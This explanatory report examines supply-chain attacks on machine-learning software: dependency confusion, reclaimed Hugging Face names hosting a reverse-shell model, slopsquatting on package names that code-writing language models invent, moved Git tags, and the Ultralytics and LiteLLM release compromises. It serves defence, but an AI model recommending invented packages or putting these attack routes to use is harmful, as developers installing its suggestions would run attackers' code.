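PyTorch learned of the package at about 4:40 p.m. GMT on Friday, December 30, five days after the first affected installations. It removed every nightly build that depended on torchtriton and asked PyPI's security team to delete the malicious version and transfer the name to PyTorch. It renamed its own package pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. Users of the stable release were not at risk.

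According to Wiz (2022), the copy's uploader said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data. Birsan's packages, by contrast, had sent back only enough to identify the machine and the user, which is all a demonstration needs. Whatever the uploader's motives, anyone whose SSH keys were taken would have been wise to replace them.

PyTorch's fix protects only one package name. It came nearly two years after Birsan published the technique, when the general weakness was already well known.

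### Abandoned names

An attacker can also take over a name that was trustworthy when a developer chose it. In May 2022, the maintainer of ctx, a small Python package, had let the web domain behind his email address expire. An attacker bought the domain, reset the maintainer's PyPI password and published versions that stole environment variables. Registering a deleted package's name is even easier. In September 2024, JFrog reported that anyone could claim the names of about 22,000 deleted PyPI packages, and that an attacker had already used one of them.

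Hugging Face had the same weakness. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after a person or organization deleted an account, anyone could register its name. The new owner could then recreate the old models' exact addresses and put different files there.

Whether users notice a change depends on how the old owner left. If an organization deletes its account, programs that load its models stop working, and their developers have a reason to investigate. The danger is greater when another firm buys the organization, moves the models to its own account and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the programs keep working and nobody updates them. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect ends and the same programs load the attacker's models without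 an error.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that let customers run Hugging Face models. In Google's Vertex AI catalog, they found models that Google had marked as verified although their authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the account names and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained control of the container running it, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained whatever permissions the customer had given the model's server. They removed the malicious code afterward and reported no attacks by anyone else.

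Searching GitHub, they found thousands of open-source projects that loaded models from names anyone could claim. Some of the names were in default settings, where a user might never see them. Kaggle, which also offers models from Hugging Face, listed several such models too. A customer can therefore receive an impostor's model from a large company's catalog without ever visiting the hub where the impostor published it. (Datasets have a similar problem with expired web domains.)

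### Names that language models invent

Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers one of those names, the next person who follows the same recommendation installs the attacker's code. This attack is called slopsquatting, a name that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

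In 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that chatbots recommended installing a package called `huggingface-cli`, which did not exist. The name belongs to a command in the `huggingface_hub` package. Lanyado registered an empty package under that name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. A research project at Alibaba also included the wrong name in its installation instructions. Mirrors and security scanners download packages automatically, so probably fewer than 30,000 people installed it.

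In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist. They gave 16 models programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and others based on descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They took package names from any installation commands, but only 7% of the output contained them, so they also asked each model which packages its code needed, as a confused user might. Then they compared the names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm.

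The models recommended 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of these did not exist. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different names.

An attacker who registers a package name invented by a language model needs the model to invent it again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name returned all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never returned for 39%. An attacker can find the recurring names by asking the model the same questions other users ask. Defenses against typosquatting would miss most invented names because they aren't misspellings of real ones. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package name,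 while 48.6% were at least six characters away.

Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same questions and five newer models, which produced 199,840 answers. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named in those answers did not exist.

| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
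| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

The rate for commercial models has therefore barely changed since 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, did far better than the open models of 2024, but it is a single large model.

Small differences between the two studies mean little, because their methods differ. Churilov read names directly from installation commands and import statements, then removed false alarms such as code that correctly imports a module whose package has another name. Those corrections and a check against the live registries lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth. The newer models may also have seen the questions during training, since Spracklen and colleagues had published them. Churilov also tested the models without search, and a coding agent that looks up a package before recommending it might rarely invent one.

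Small open models still invent many package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended. The worst, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, invented nearly half. The average would have been 32.3% if the study had counted modules that come with Python as invented packages, so figures from studies with looser methods may be too high.

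All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models at once. Few people seem to be trying this. Of 2,282 invented names, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names public for most of that time. People registered those names no more often than the unpublished ones, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect from publication.

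Even the malicious package may have had nothing to do with language models, because its author could have chosen the name for other reasons. Nobody had publicly documented a real slopsquatting attack as of July 2026. By contrast, Spracklen and colleagues cite more than 1,200 documented attacks over six years that used older kinds of package-name confusion. However, at least 23 of the names the models suggested had once belonged to malware that the registries removed.

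### What the registries enforce

PyPI and Hugging Face have adopted different parts of the older remedies.

| Remedy | PyPI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved names | Yes: a list of prohibited names, and rules that treat some spelling variants as the same name | Partly: only one account can hold each owner name, but lookalikes are possible |
| Prefixes that belong to one owner | No | Yes: every model's name starts with its owner's |
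| Proof of identity before publishing | No | No |
| Retired names that nobody can register again | No, for packages that owners deleted (2024) | No, for deleted accounts (September 2025) |

Reserved names work best against errors that a registry can predict. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team more than 100 names that several models had invented, the team replied that its existing rules left 41 of them open to registration. Those rules were presumably written to catch human typing errors, so this is a fairly good result. But a registry can't list every name that a model might invent, and blocking every name similar to a popular one would also block legitimate new packages.

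Owned prefixes give a stronger guarantee. On npm, only the owner of the prefix `@ember` can publish a package whose name begins with it, so nobody else could register four of the 16 npm names on Churilov's shared list. Hugging Face's owner names work the same way, but they don't stop an attacker from choosing a similar name. The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter could not publish as OpenAI, so they published as Open-OSS and relied on people not to look closely. A badge for verified organizations also protects only those who check for it, and does nothing for a program that loads a model by name.

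A single trusted index would have stopped the torchtriton attack. If pip checks only one index, and its operator decides which public packages to copy there, pip never considers a stranger's upload to PyPI. Users have to set pip up this way themselves. The newer installer uv is safer by default because it stops at the first index that has a package of the right name. Someone has to maintain the private index and keep its copies up to date, which is easier for a large company than for an individual developer.

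Retiring names would close the gap that Saraf and Balassiano found, and it is probably the easiest of these remedies, since a hub only has to refuse a registration. npm already does something similar when it replaces a malicious package with a placeholder. Thirteen of the names that Churilov's models suggested led to such placeholders. With a permanent ban, an owner who deletes an account by mistake may be unable to get the name back, and people could make good names unavailable by registering and abandoning them. A hub could avoid most of these problems by retiring only names whose models people had downloaded.

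Google and PyPI have added partial defenses. Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans its catalog every day, blocking the deployment of Hugging Face models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. In 2025, PyPI began checking for expired email domains, the weakness exploited in the ctx attack. Users can also keep their own copies of models, or pin an exact version so that a replacement under the same name won't load.

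Checking that a package exists before installing it is a weak safeguard against invented names because, as Spracklen and colleagues explain, the check passes as soon as an attacker registers the name. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that half of the names its detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so an existence check would have let them through. One was `pil`, a natural mistake because programmers import the image library Pillow under the name PIL.

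Giving the model a list of relevant real packages before it answers helps more. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, this cut the rate of invented Python package names from 24.7% to 11.5%. Spracklen and colleagues got a larger reduction, from 16.1% to 2.7%, by retraining a DeepSeek model on answers that contained only real packages. But the retrained model solved only 25.3% of a standard set of programming problems, down from 51.4%.

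## What happens when a project does not fix the version it uses?

The complaint sorter began with the command `pip install transformers`, which names a package but no version. Even when the package comes from the right owner, pip installs the newest release. If the developer rebuilds her container next month, she may get different code without having changed anything. Usually the new code is better, but sometimes it breaks her program, and occasionally it is malware. In early 2026, a malicious release of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, reached users whose projects were set to install the latest version.

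### From no version to a full lockfile

Python developers usually list a project's dependencies in a file called `requirements.txt`. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) notes that version numbers in this file are optional. A project can therefore have the file without fixing any versions. The table shows how tightly a developer can fix a package's version, and the equivalent for a model loaded with `from_pretrained`, Hugging Face's standard loading function.

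| Level | Package | Model | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No version | `transformers` | No `revision` setting, which loads the default branch | Nothing |
| Range | `transformers>=4.40,<5` | No equivalent | Major updates |
| Exact name | `transformers==4.40.0` | `revision="v1.0"`, a tag | New releases of that one package; ordinary edits to the model |
| Hash | The exact version plus a hash of the file | `revision` set to a full commit hash | A different file under the same name |
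| Lockfile | Exact versions and hashes for every dependency | No standard equivalent | Unplanned changes anywhere in the dependency tree |

Ranges rely on semantic versioning, a convention for three-part version numbers. The first part changes when an update might break other programs, the second when it adds features, and the third when it only fixes bugs. By default, npm writes ranges such as `^1.2.0`, which accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to but not including 2.0.0. If 1.2.1 fixes a security flaw in 1.2.0, projects with this range get the fix at their next fresh install. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) points out that attackers often disguise malicious releases as small bug fixes so that they spread the same way.

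Pinning a package to an exact version prevents this for that package, because PyPI and npm don't let publishers replace a file they have already released. But if the developer pins only `transformers`, the packages it depends on can still change, within ranges that the `transformers` maintainers chose.

If she records a hash, she no longer has to rely on the registry to keep the file the same. Pip computes the hash of whatever it downloads and stops if it doesn't match the recorded one. This would have blocked the fake torchtriton package, because its hash could not have matched that of PyTorch's file. Once one package in the list has a hash, pip requires hashes for all the others too, including transitive dependencies. Such a list is tedious to write by hand, so tools generate it as a lockfile. But if a release was already malicious when she created the lockfile, she will keep installing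 the same malware.

Models on Hugging Face are stored in Git repositories, which record each saved version of the files as a commit. Without a `revision` setting, `from_pretrained` loads the newest commit on the default branch, normally called `main`. A tag is a label attached to one commit, but the repository's owner can move it to another. Branches, tags and "latest" are mutable references, meaning the content can change while the name stays the same. Git computes a commit's hash from its files and history, so the hash always refers to the same files.

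A developer has to fix the version separately for each component she loads. In an example from *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one line of code loads the tokenizer and another loads the model. If she fixes only the model's version, the tokenizer can still change.

Models have no equivalent of a version range because their version numbers have no agreed meaning. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined 52,227 language models and found 148 different naming practices. Where names distinguished major from minor versions, the kinds of changes did not differ significantly between the two. Neither the version name nor the documentation reflected 40.87% of the changes to weight files. A developer who loads the default branch can therefore receive new weights without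 notice.

### How moved tags exposed passwords and keys

In March 2025, attackers targeted `tj-actions/changed-files`, a GitHub Action that lists the files a code change affects. A GitHub Action is a ready-made step that developers add to a build pipeline. Projects name the version they want by its tag, such as `v45`, or by a commit hash, and the attack showed how little protection a tag gives.

The attackers added a malicious commit to the action's repository and moved the existing tags to it. NVD's *CVE-2025-30066 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, lists every tag from v1 to v45.0.7 as affected on March 14 and 15. Even a project that had used the same version for years therefore ran the malicious code the next time its pipeline started.

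The code searched the memory of the program running the pipeline for passwords and access keys, then printed them in the pipeline's log. OX Security reported no sign that the code sent secrets to an outside server, but in public repositories the attackers, like anyone else, could read them in the logs. According to StepSecurity, GitHub restored the action late on March 15. StepSecurity later found that attackers had also compromised several actions published by another organization, reviewdog.

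More than 23,000 repositories used the action, according to OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025). Far fewer may have leaked anything, because a pipeline had to run during the attack and hold secrets worth stealing.

OX Security found that projects that named the action by its commit hash kept running the old code and were safe unless they updated. Projects that named an exact version, such as `v45.0.7`, had no more protection than those that asked for `v45`. Many of their developers probably thought they had pinned the action, and on PyPI or npm an exact version number would have kept them on the same code.

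The same attack could work on models. PyTorch Hub, another way to share models, loads Python code from GitHub repositories, and its users commonly choose a version by tag, as in `pytorch/vision:v0.10.0`. Anyone who gained control of such a repository could point its tags to different code.

### How many projects pin their models

Yasmin and colleagues studied how open-source projects record the models they depend on. They began with 28,575 GitHub repositories known to load models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub and took a random sample of those with at least 100 stars. After excluding tutorials, toolkits and similar projects, they had 401 applications that used a model for their main function.

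Only 47 of the 401 projects (12%) stated a model version. That count includes projects that used tags, which a model's owner can move to a different version, so the share protected from such changes may be lower. All 47 stated the version in source code, never in a settings file or the documentation.

In the same study, 58.9% of the applications named their models only in source code, and just 21.2% listed all of them somewhere else, such as in the documentation. Applications that used several models, about half of the sample, were even less likely to list them all. This matters most after someone discovers a malicious model. A firm can search its dependency lists to learn which projects use an ordinary package, but to find a model it would have to search the code, and some programs choose a model only while running.

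The code dates from February 2024, but a newer study suggests that the problem is still common. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) looked for nine risky habits in 692 open-source projects that use language models. The most common was calling a model without fixing its version, which 381 of the projects (55%) did at least once.

The earlier *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in 72 of 200 projects (36%). The later study used a larger, different sample and a revised detection tool, so the two figures don't show that pinning became rarer.

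The 55% figure is also imprecise. When the researchers checked the revised tool by hand, 13 of its 97 warnings about versions were wrong, and it missed 14 of 98 real cases. The tool reads one file at a time, so it can't detect a version that a developer has set in another file. One false warning is enough to count a whole project as affected, which could inflate the project total, although missed cases could lower it. The figure doesn't conflict with Yasmin and colleagues' 12%, because they counted projects that stated a version, whereas Chenail-Larcher and colleagues counted projects with at least one unpinned call and included models that run on a provider's servers.

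Pinning versions would take little work in most projects, because the unpinned calls were in only 3.2% of the files. Mahmoudi and colleagues think developers copy a model name throughout the code once a project has adopted it. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues recommend sending all model calls through one shared piece of code that rejects names without a fixed version.

### How machine-learning projects record their packages

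Machine-learning and research code also has a poor record with ordinary packages. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) examined 22,578 Python notebooks that accompanied research papers. For 15,817 of them, the authors had listed the packages in a standard file. The researchers could install every listed package for 10,388 of these, about two thirds. An earlier paper with the same title (2022) found that only 1.93% of its notebooks came with a Pipfile, a format whose tool normally also creates a lockfile.

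Neither paper measured pinning directly, and a failed installation doesn't prove that a project left a version unpinned. Pinned versions can also fail to install when a registry no longer carries them or they don't work with a newer version of Python.

van Oort, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *The Prevalence of Code Smells in Machine Learning projects*, ran into both problems when they tried to install 74 machine-learning projects. For 42 of them, the dependency file worked as it was. For the other 32, the researchers had to generate, write or repair one.

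Many of the broken files seemed to come from `pip freeze`, a command that lists every package on the developer's machine with its exact version. These files pinned every version, but they also included packages unrelated to the project. One research project from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, listed a tool for downloading YouTube videos and several parts of the author's operating system. Other files required experimental TensorFlow builds that were no longer on PyPI. The lists also didn't separate the packages a project used directly from those installed as dependencies, so a maintainer would struggle to tell which ones were safe to update.

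None of these studies compared machine-learning code with other Python projects, so they can't show that machine-learning developers are worse at this than other Python developers. Python's tooling is part of the problem. *Project smells* (2022), a study of code quality in machine-learning projects, observed that Python lacked a standard, reproducible system for managing dependencies, which JavaScript, Go and Rust had. It considered this a particular problem for data scientists, who tend to have less training in software engineering. Python's developers accepted a standard lockfile format only in 2025.

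### When the model runs on someone else's servers

A developer who uses a hosted model, such as one of OpenAI's, never receives the weights. Her program sends text and a model name to the provider's API. The name may be an alias like `gpt-4o`, which the provider can point to a newer model at any time, or a dated version like `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues warn that the weights, built-in instructions and safety filters behind an alias can all change without notice.

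Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. They overstate the problem when they add that users had no way to select an earlier version, since OpenAI did offer developers dated versions of GPT-4 at the time. But a dated version is a weaker guarantee than a commit hash, because developers don't have the model file to hash and must trust the provider to keep serving the same model under the same name.

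The provider also decides how long to keep an old version available. If the developer has written her instructions and set her quality checks for one model and the provider retires it, she can restore old copies of her own work but not the model. Someone who uses an open-weight model can avoid this by keeping a copy of the files.

Fixing the version of each part separately also doesn't guarantee that the parts work together. Many AI systems search documents using an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that a program can compare. The search index works properly only with the embedding model that built it. If someone updates that model without rebuilding the index, the system keeps running but finds less relevant documents. Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile that covers a whole AI system, including these pairings, but no standard one exists.

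### Why pinning direct dependencies does so little

Security specialists often recommend pinning. In a survey cited by He and colleagues, experts and developers ranked it among the three defenses against supply chain attacks with the best ratio of usefulness to cost. But when He and colleagues tested pinning on npm, the results were disappointing.

Researchers took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories, and made a second version of each project's dependency list that pinned every direct dependency. They then used npm to work out the full dependency tree for both lists at five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. In each tree, they counted the floating dependencies, which accept new releases automatically. This count measures how many openings an attacker would have, assuming attackers are equally likely to choose any package, and does not measure real attacks.

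Pinning barely reduced the average number of floating dependencies, from 432 to 428. A typical GitHub repository in the sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones, and its developers could pin only the direct ones.

The effect also depended on the size of the tree. In He and colleagues' statistical model, pinning the direct dependencies of a project with *n* dependencies in total changes the natural logarithm of the number of floating ones by roughly

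−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*n*)

Pinning works out to about 17% fewer floating dependencies in a project with 50 dependencies, but about 6% more in a project with 1,000. By the unrounded figures, it starts to increase the number of floating dependencies once a project has 498 dependencies, a size that 26% of the GitHub repositories reached.

Pinning can make a project less secure because npm installs separate copies of a package when version requirements conflict. Suppose a project uses packages A and B, and both need package C. If npm can choose recent versions of A and B, it can often find one version of C that suits both. If the developer pins A to an old version that needs an old C, while B needs a newer one, npm installs two copies of C. Each copy has its own version range and perhaps its own further dependencies, which gives an attacker more ways to attack the project.

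Pip, by contrast, allows only one version of each package in an environment, and reports an error if it can't find one that meets every requirement. In such systems, He and colleagues expect pinning to bring a small benefit rather than harm, but to cause more conflicts for developers to resolve. For most machine-learning projects, which use Python, the more relevant half of the finding is therefore that pinning only direct dependencies leaves most of the dependency tree unpinned.

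Pinning also leaves projects with more vulnerable and outdated dependencies. Over the five dates, projects had an average of 2.13 dependencies with known vulnerabilities without pinning and 2.70 with it. The number of outdated direct dependencies rose from 5.96 to 8.78. He and colleagues assumed that nobody updated the pinned versions during the year, so a team that updates them would do better. For a team that never does, the gap would presumably keep growing after the first year.

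He and colleagues also simulated a shared approach, in which the maintainers of 100 well-chosen npm packages pin their dependencies and review every update. This reduced the average reach of an attack by 30%, and the reduction would be 76% if npm let those maintainers pass on exact versions for their entire dependency trees. Both numbers are optimistic, because the simulation assumed the maintainers would check each update immediately and recognize every malicious one. Still, persuading 100 maintainers to do this is much more realistic than persuading everyone who uses npm.

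Pinning a model is simpler than pinning a package because one commit hash normally covers the weights, tokenizer and settings, so there is no large tree of transitive dependencies to pin separately. The main exceptions are adapters, which need a base model from another repository, and models that fetch their code from elsewhere.

### Lockfiles, automatic updates and waiting periods

He et al. recommend that application developers use lockfiles instead of pinning direct dependencies one by one. A lockfile also fixes the transitive dependencies, so a rebuild on a new machine doesn't bring in new releases. In their sample, 44% of the GitHub repositories included a lockfile.

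Lockfiles also have limits. The developer of the complaint sorter can lock everything that goes into her container, but if she published her code as an npm package instead, npm would ignore her lockfile when other people installed the package, and choose versions from the ranges she had declared. And if she regenerates the whole lockfile to get one security fix, she may accept dozens of unrelated releases that she has not looked at.

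Update bots such as GitHub's Dependabot automate part of this work. A bot detects a new release, proposes a change to the lockfile and runs the project's tests. Some teams let it accept the change automatically if the tests pass. He et al. note that bots can send so many notifications that developers tire of them. Automatic acceptance also brings back much of the risk that the lockfile removed, since malware that steals passwords won't usually cause a test to fail. During the tj-actions attack, a bot that replaced an old commit hash with the newest one could have put the malicious code into an otherwise safe project.

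A waiting period reduces this risk. The developer sets her tools to ignore any release less than, say, seven days old, hoping someone will discover a malicious one before then. Several tools now have such a setting, including Dependabot and the Python installer uv. npm's `--before` option, which He and colleagues used to reconstruct old dependency trees, can also impose a waiting period because it makes npm ignore everything published after a chosen date.

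Limited evidence suggests that waiting before installing new releases helps avoid supply chain attacks. In November 2025, the security engineer William Woodruff looked at ten recent attacks and estimated how long each had remained a danger. Eight lasted less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have avoided them. A 14-day wait would have avoided all but one, the backdoor in the compression tool xz, which went unnoticed for about five weeks. The sample is small and limited to well-known attacks, so it excludes any that remain undiscovered.

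Older cases are more mixed. A seven-day wait would have stopped the fake torchtriton package, which PyTorch discovered after five days. It would not have helped against event-stream, where the malicious dependency lasted eleven weeks, or against the SolarWinds update, which went undetected for months. He and colleagues also cite 2020 research in which malicious packages remained available for an average of 209 days. Many of these were probably obscure packages that few people had installed or examined, and a few very old ones can greatly raise an average. Waiting therefore seems to work best against hijacked releases of popular packages, which security companies scan soon after publication, and much less well against lookalike packages that nobody monitors.

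A tool that checks a version's age can also miss a moved tag. The tj-actions tag `v45.0.7` belonged to an existing release, so it could have passed an age check while pointing to a new commit. Projects that wait before updating therefore also need to pin hashes. Attackers can also evade a waiting period by writing malware that does nothing for the first few weeks.

A waiting period delays security fixes, so Dependabot exempts updates that fix a published vulnerability. The exemption depends on somebody publishing the vulnerability promptly, but the database entry for the flaw in PyTorch's weights-only mode appeared eleven weeks after the fix. Even without the exemption, a developer with a seven-day wait would have had that fix ten weeks before the entry appeared.

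Developers who want to wait before using a new version of a model have to do so manually, because `from_pretrained` has no setting for a minimum age. Waiting might be worth the trouble. The reverse shell that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face was there for only three days, so a developer who checked the date of a model's latest commit, waited a week and then pinned that commit would have avoided it.

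## Can an official, signed release be malicious?

It can. On October 21, 2026, LiteLLM's release pipeline "built, signed and published" a version of the library that stole passwords and access keys, as LiteLLM later put it. The malicious version had the right name and came from the project's real account, and its container images carried the project's signature. SolarWinds customers had also received malicious code in official, signed releases in 2020. Since then, developers have built much better ways to prove where a release came from, and LiteLLM was using several of them.

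### How code becomes a release

A Python project usually keeps its source code in a GitHub repository. To make a release, a maintainer picks a commit and starts a workflow, a script that a service such as GitHub Actions runs on a temporary machine. The workflow copies the source onto that machine, installs the tools it needs and builds the package. It normally produces an sdist, which is an archive of the source, and one or more wheels, which are ready to install. Then it uploads them to PyPI.

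An attacker can tamper with the source, the tools, or files that the build service saves between runs. An attacker who steals the right password can also skip the pipeline and upload a file made elsewhere. The remedies that registries and build services have adopted work best against this last attack.

### What each remedy proves

For years, maintainers uploaded packages to PyPI with an API token, a long password that worked from any computer until someone revoked it. In April 2023, PyPI introduced Trusted Publishing as an alternative. A maintainer registers with PyPI, once, the repository and workflow that may publish the package. Each time that workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed statement of its identity. PyPI checks the statement and returns a token that expires after 15 minutes, so the project no longer has a permanent token for anyone to steal. The check establishes which workflow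 sent the file, but not whether the file is safe or who caused the workflow to run.

Signatures used to have a similar weakness, because the maintainer had to keep a signing key secret for years. Sigstore, a free public service, can replace that long-lived key with one made for a single use. It issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that ties the key to an email address or a workflow. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without detection, and the signing tool discards the key. A user can then check that the signature matches the file and came from the expected identity. Cosign, the Sigstore project's tool for signing container images, supports this "keyless" method but also works with an ordinary stored key.

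A signature alone doesn't show how a file was made. In-toto, which began as a research project at New York University, provides a standard format for attestations that record this information. An in-toto attestation identifies a file by its hash and contains a claim about it, for example that a certain workflow built it from a certain commit. A project can also list the steps a release should go through and who may perform each one, so a program can check whether any were skipped. Since November 2024, PyPI has accepted in-toto attestations signed through Sigstore.

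SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google proposed in 2021, grades how hard it would be to fake a record of a build.

| Build level | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the build happened | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Changes to the file or the record after the build |
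| 3 | A service that isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys away from the project's build script | Interference from another build; forged records |

These remedies show which pipeline built a file and, if the record is complete, which source it used, but not whether the source was free of malicious code or whether the person who approved the release was honest. If an attacker gets malicious code into the source, the pipeline can build it at SLSA level 3 and attach a completely accurate attestation. SLSA added separate levels for source code in 2025, and the highest requires two trusted people to review each change. Even then, an attacker who controls both people's accounts can pass the review.

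Someone also has to check the attestations. PyPI verifies them on upload but doesn't require them, and pip has traditionally ignored them when installing packages.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics publishes the popular YOLO image models and a Python package for running them. In December 2024, four versions of the package contained a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. A few days later, PyPI published an analysis by Seth Larson, its security developer.

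The attack began with a pull request, a proposed change that anyone with a GitHub account can submit. Ultralytics had a workflow that automatically formatted incoming pull requests. It ran with some of the project's privileges and inserted the name of the submitter's branch directly into a command. The attacker submitted a pull request from a branch whose name contained commands, and the workflow ran them. Programmers have known about this kind of mistake for decades from databases, where text typed into a web form could become part of a command. A researcher had reported the flaw in the workflow in August 2024, and the maintainers had fixed it, but a later change brought it back.

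The formatting workflow could not publish packages, so the attacker reached the release workflow through the build cache, where GitHub Actions saves downloaded files to speed up later runs. The attacker put altered files in the cache, and the release workflow loaded them the next time it ran. Version 8.3.41 appeared on December 4 and stayed on PyPI for about twelve hours. The maintainers then released 8.3.42 as a clean replacement, but they had not yet found the cause, and the new version contained the same miner.

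Ultralytics was using Trusted Publishing, and both versions had valid attestations. The attestations did not stop the attack, but they made the investigation much easier because they recorded the exact commit and workflow behind each file. The source at that commit was clean, so investigators could conclude that the malicious code had entered during the build.

Two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, appeared on December 7 without attestations. The attacker had uploaded them directly, using a PyPI API token that Ultralytics had never revoked after switching to Trusted Publishing. A tool that required attestations would have rejected these two versions but accepted the first two. SLSA level 3 would have addressed the first two, because it forbids one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses.

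### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a library that works with more than 100 language-model services. It also comes as a proxy server that holds a whole team's keys to those services, which makes it an attractive target.

The first attack on LiteLLM came through Trivy, a widely used scanner for known software security flaws. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the attackers got into Trivy through a GitHub workflow that ran code from pull requests with elevated privileges, the same general weakness as at Ultralytics. On March 19, they published a malicious version of Trivy. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that they also moved 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Action to malicious code.

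LiteLLM's pipeline ran the Trivy scanner in each build. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version, so it picked up the malicious code, which copied LiteLLM's PyPI token from the build machine. BoostSecurity considered the exact route unconfirmed. On March 24, the attackers used the token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 without going through LiteLLM's normal release process. Both versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The attackers, who call themselves TeamPCP, also changed a repository's description to "teampcp owns BerriAI", referring to the company behind LiteLLM. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police have since charged two men they believe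 to be members of the group.

Well-known precautions could have stopped this. Pinning Trivy by hash would have kept the malicious scanner out. Running the scanner and the publishing step on separate machines would have kept the scanner from reading the token. Trusted Publishing would have left no permanent PyPI token to steal.

LiteLLM adopted most of these ideas quickly. It paused releases, and on March 30 it announced a new pipeline with isolated steps. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* explain that the company was moving to Trusted Publishing and to Cosign signatures, so that users could confirm that a release came from LiteLLM. The document lists stolen registry passwords, altered files and moved tags as dangers that signatures would cover. This is a fair description of what signatures do, but it leaves out the possibility that LiteLLM's own pipeline might sign something malicious.

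According to Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, by October the company was building releases from a separate repository and had locked its version tags on Docker Hub, a container image registry, so that they could not be changed.

### LiteLLM, October 2026

The fullest account of the second attack is *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), which Wang wrote with Oliver Jensen, LiteLLM's director of security. It appeared two days after the attack and corrects parts of the company's earlier updates.

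LiteLLM had been experimenting with a platform on which AI agents wrote code and proposed changes to its repositories. On May 27, someone committed a settings file to a public repository, exposing the platform's master key. The staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

The agents needed access to GitHub to propose changes, so LiteLLM had given the platform an unrestricted token from the GitHub organization owner's account. On October 10, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took this token, gaining an owner's control over every LiteLLM repository. Two-factor login gave no protection, because GitHub issues tokens of this type after the user has logged in and does not ask whoever holds one for a second factor again, even before sensitive changes.

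The attacker used it to collect more keys by adding code to side branches of internal repositories. When the pipelines ran this code, it exposed any secrets they held. The attacker obtained tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainers' rights and tokens for several internal systems, and searched those systems mainly for keys to AI providers' services.

The attacker then proposed a change to the release repository that would make it fetch LiteLLM's source from a malicious repository. Strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and pushed it anyway.

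The attacker still had to get the release approved. Normally an authorized engineer had to start each release, and a special account, usable only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office, had to approve it. But the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to release bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started it with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

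Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on October 21 and the container registries seven minutes later. The attacker's images also replaced those behind tags such as `latest` and `main-stable`, which are meant to move with each release. LiteLLM learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00. Park credits the first report to researchers at the security company Upwind. LiteLLM had the PyPI release frozen by 13:23 but didn't finish removing the container images until 14:20, because it first had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry.

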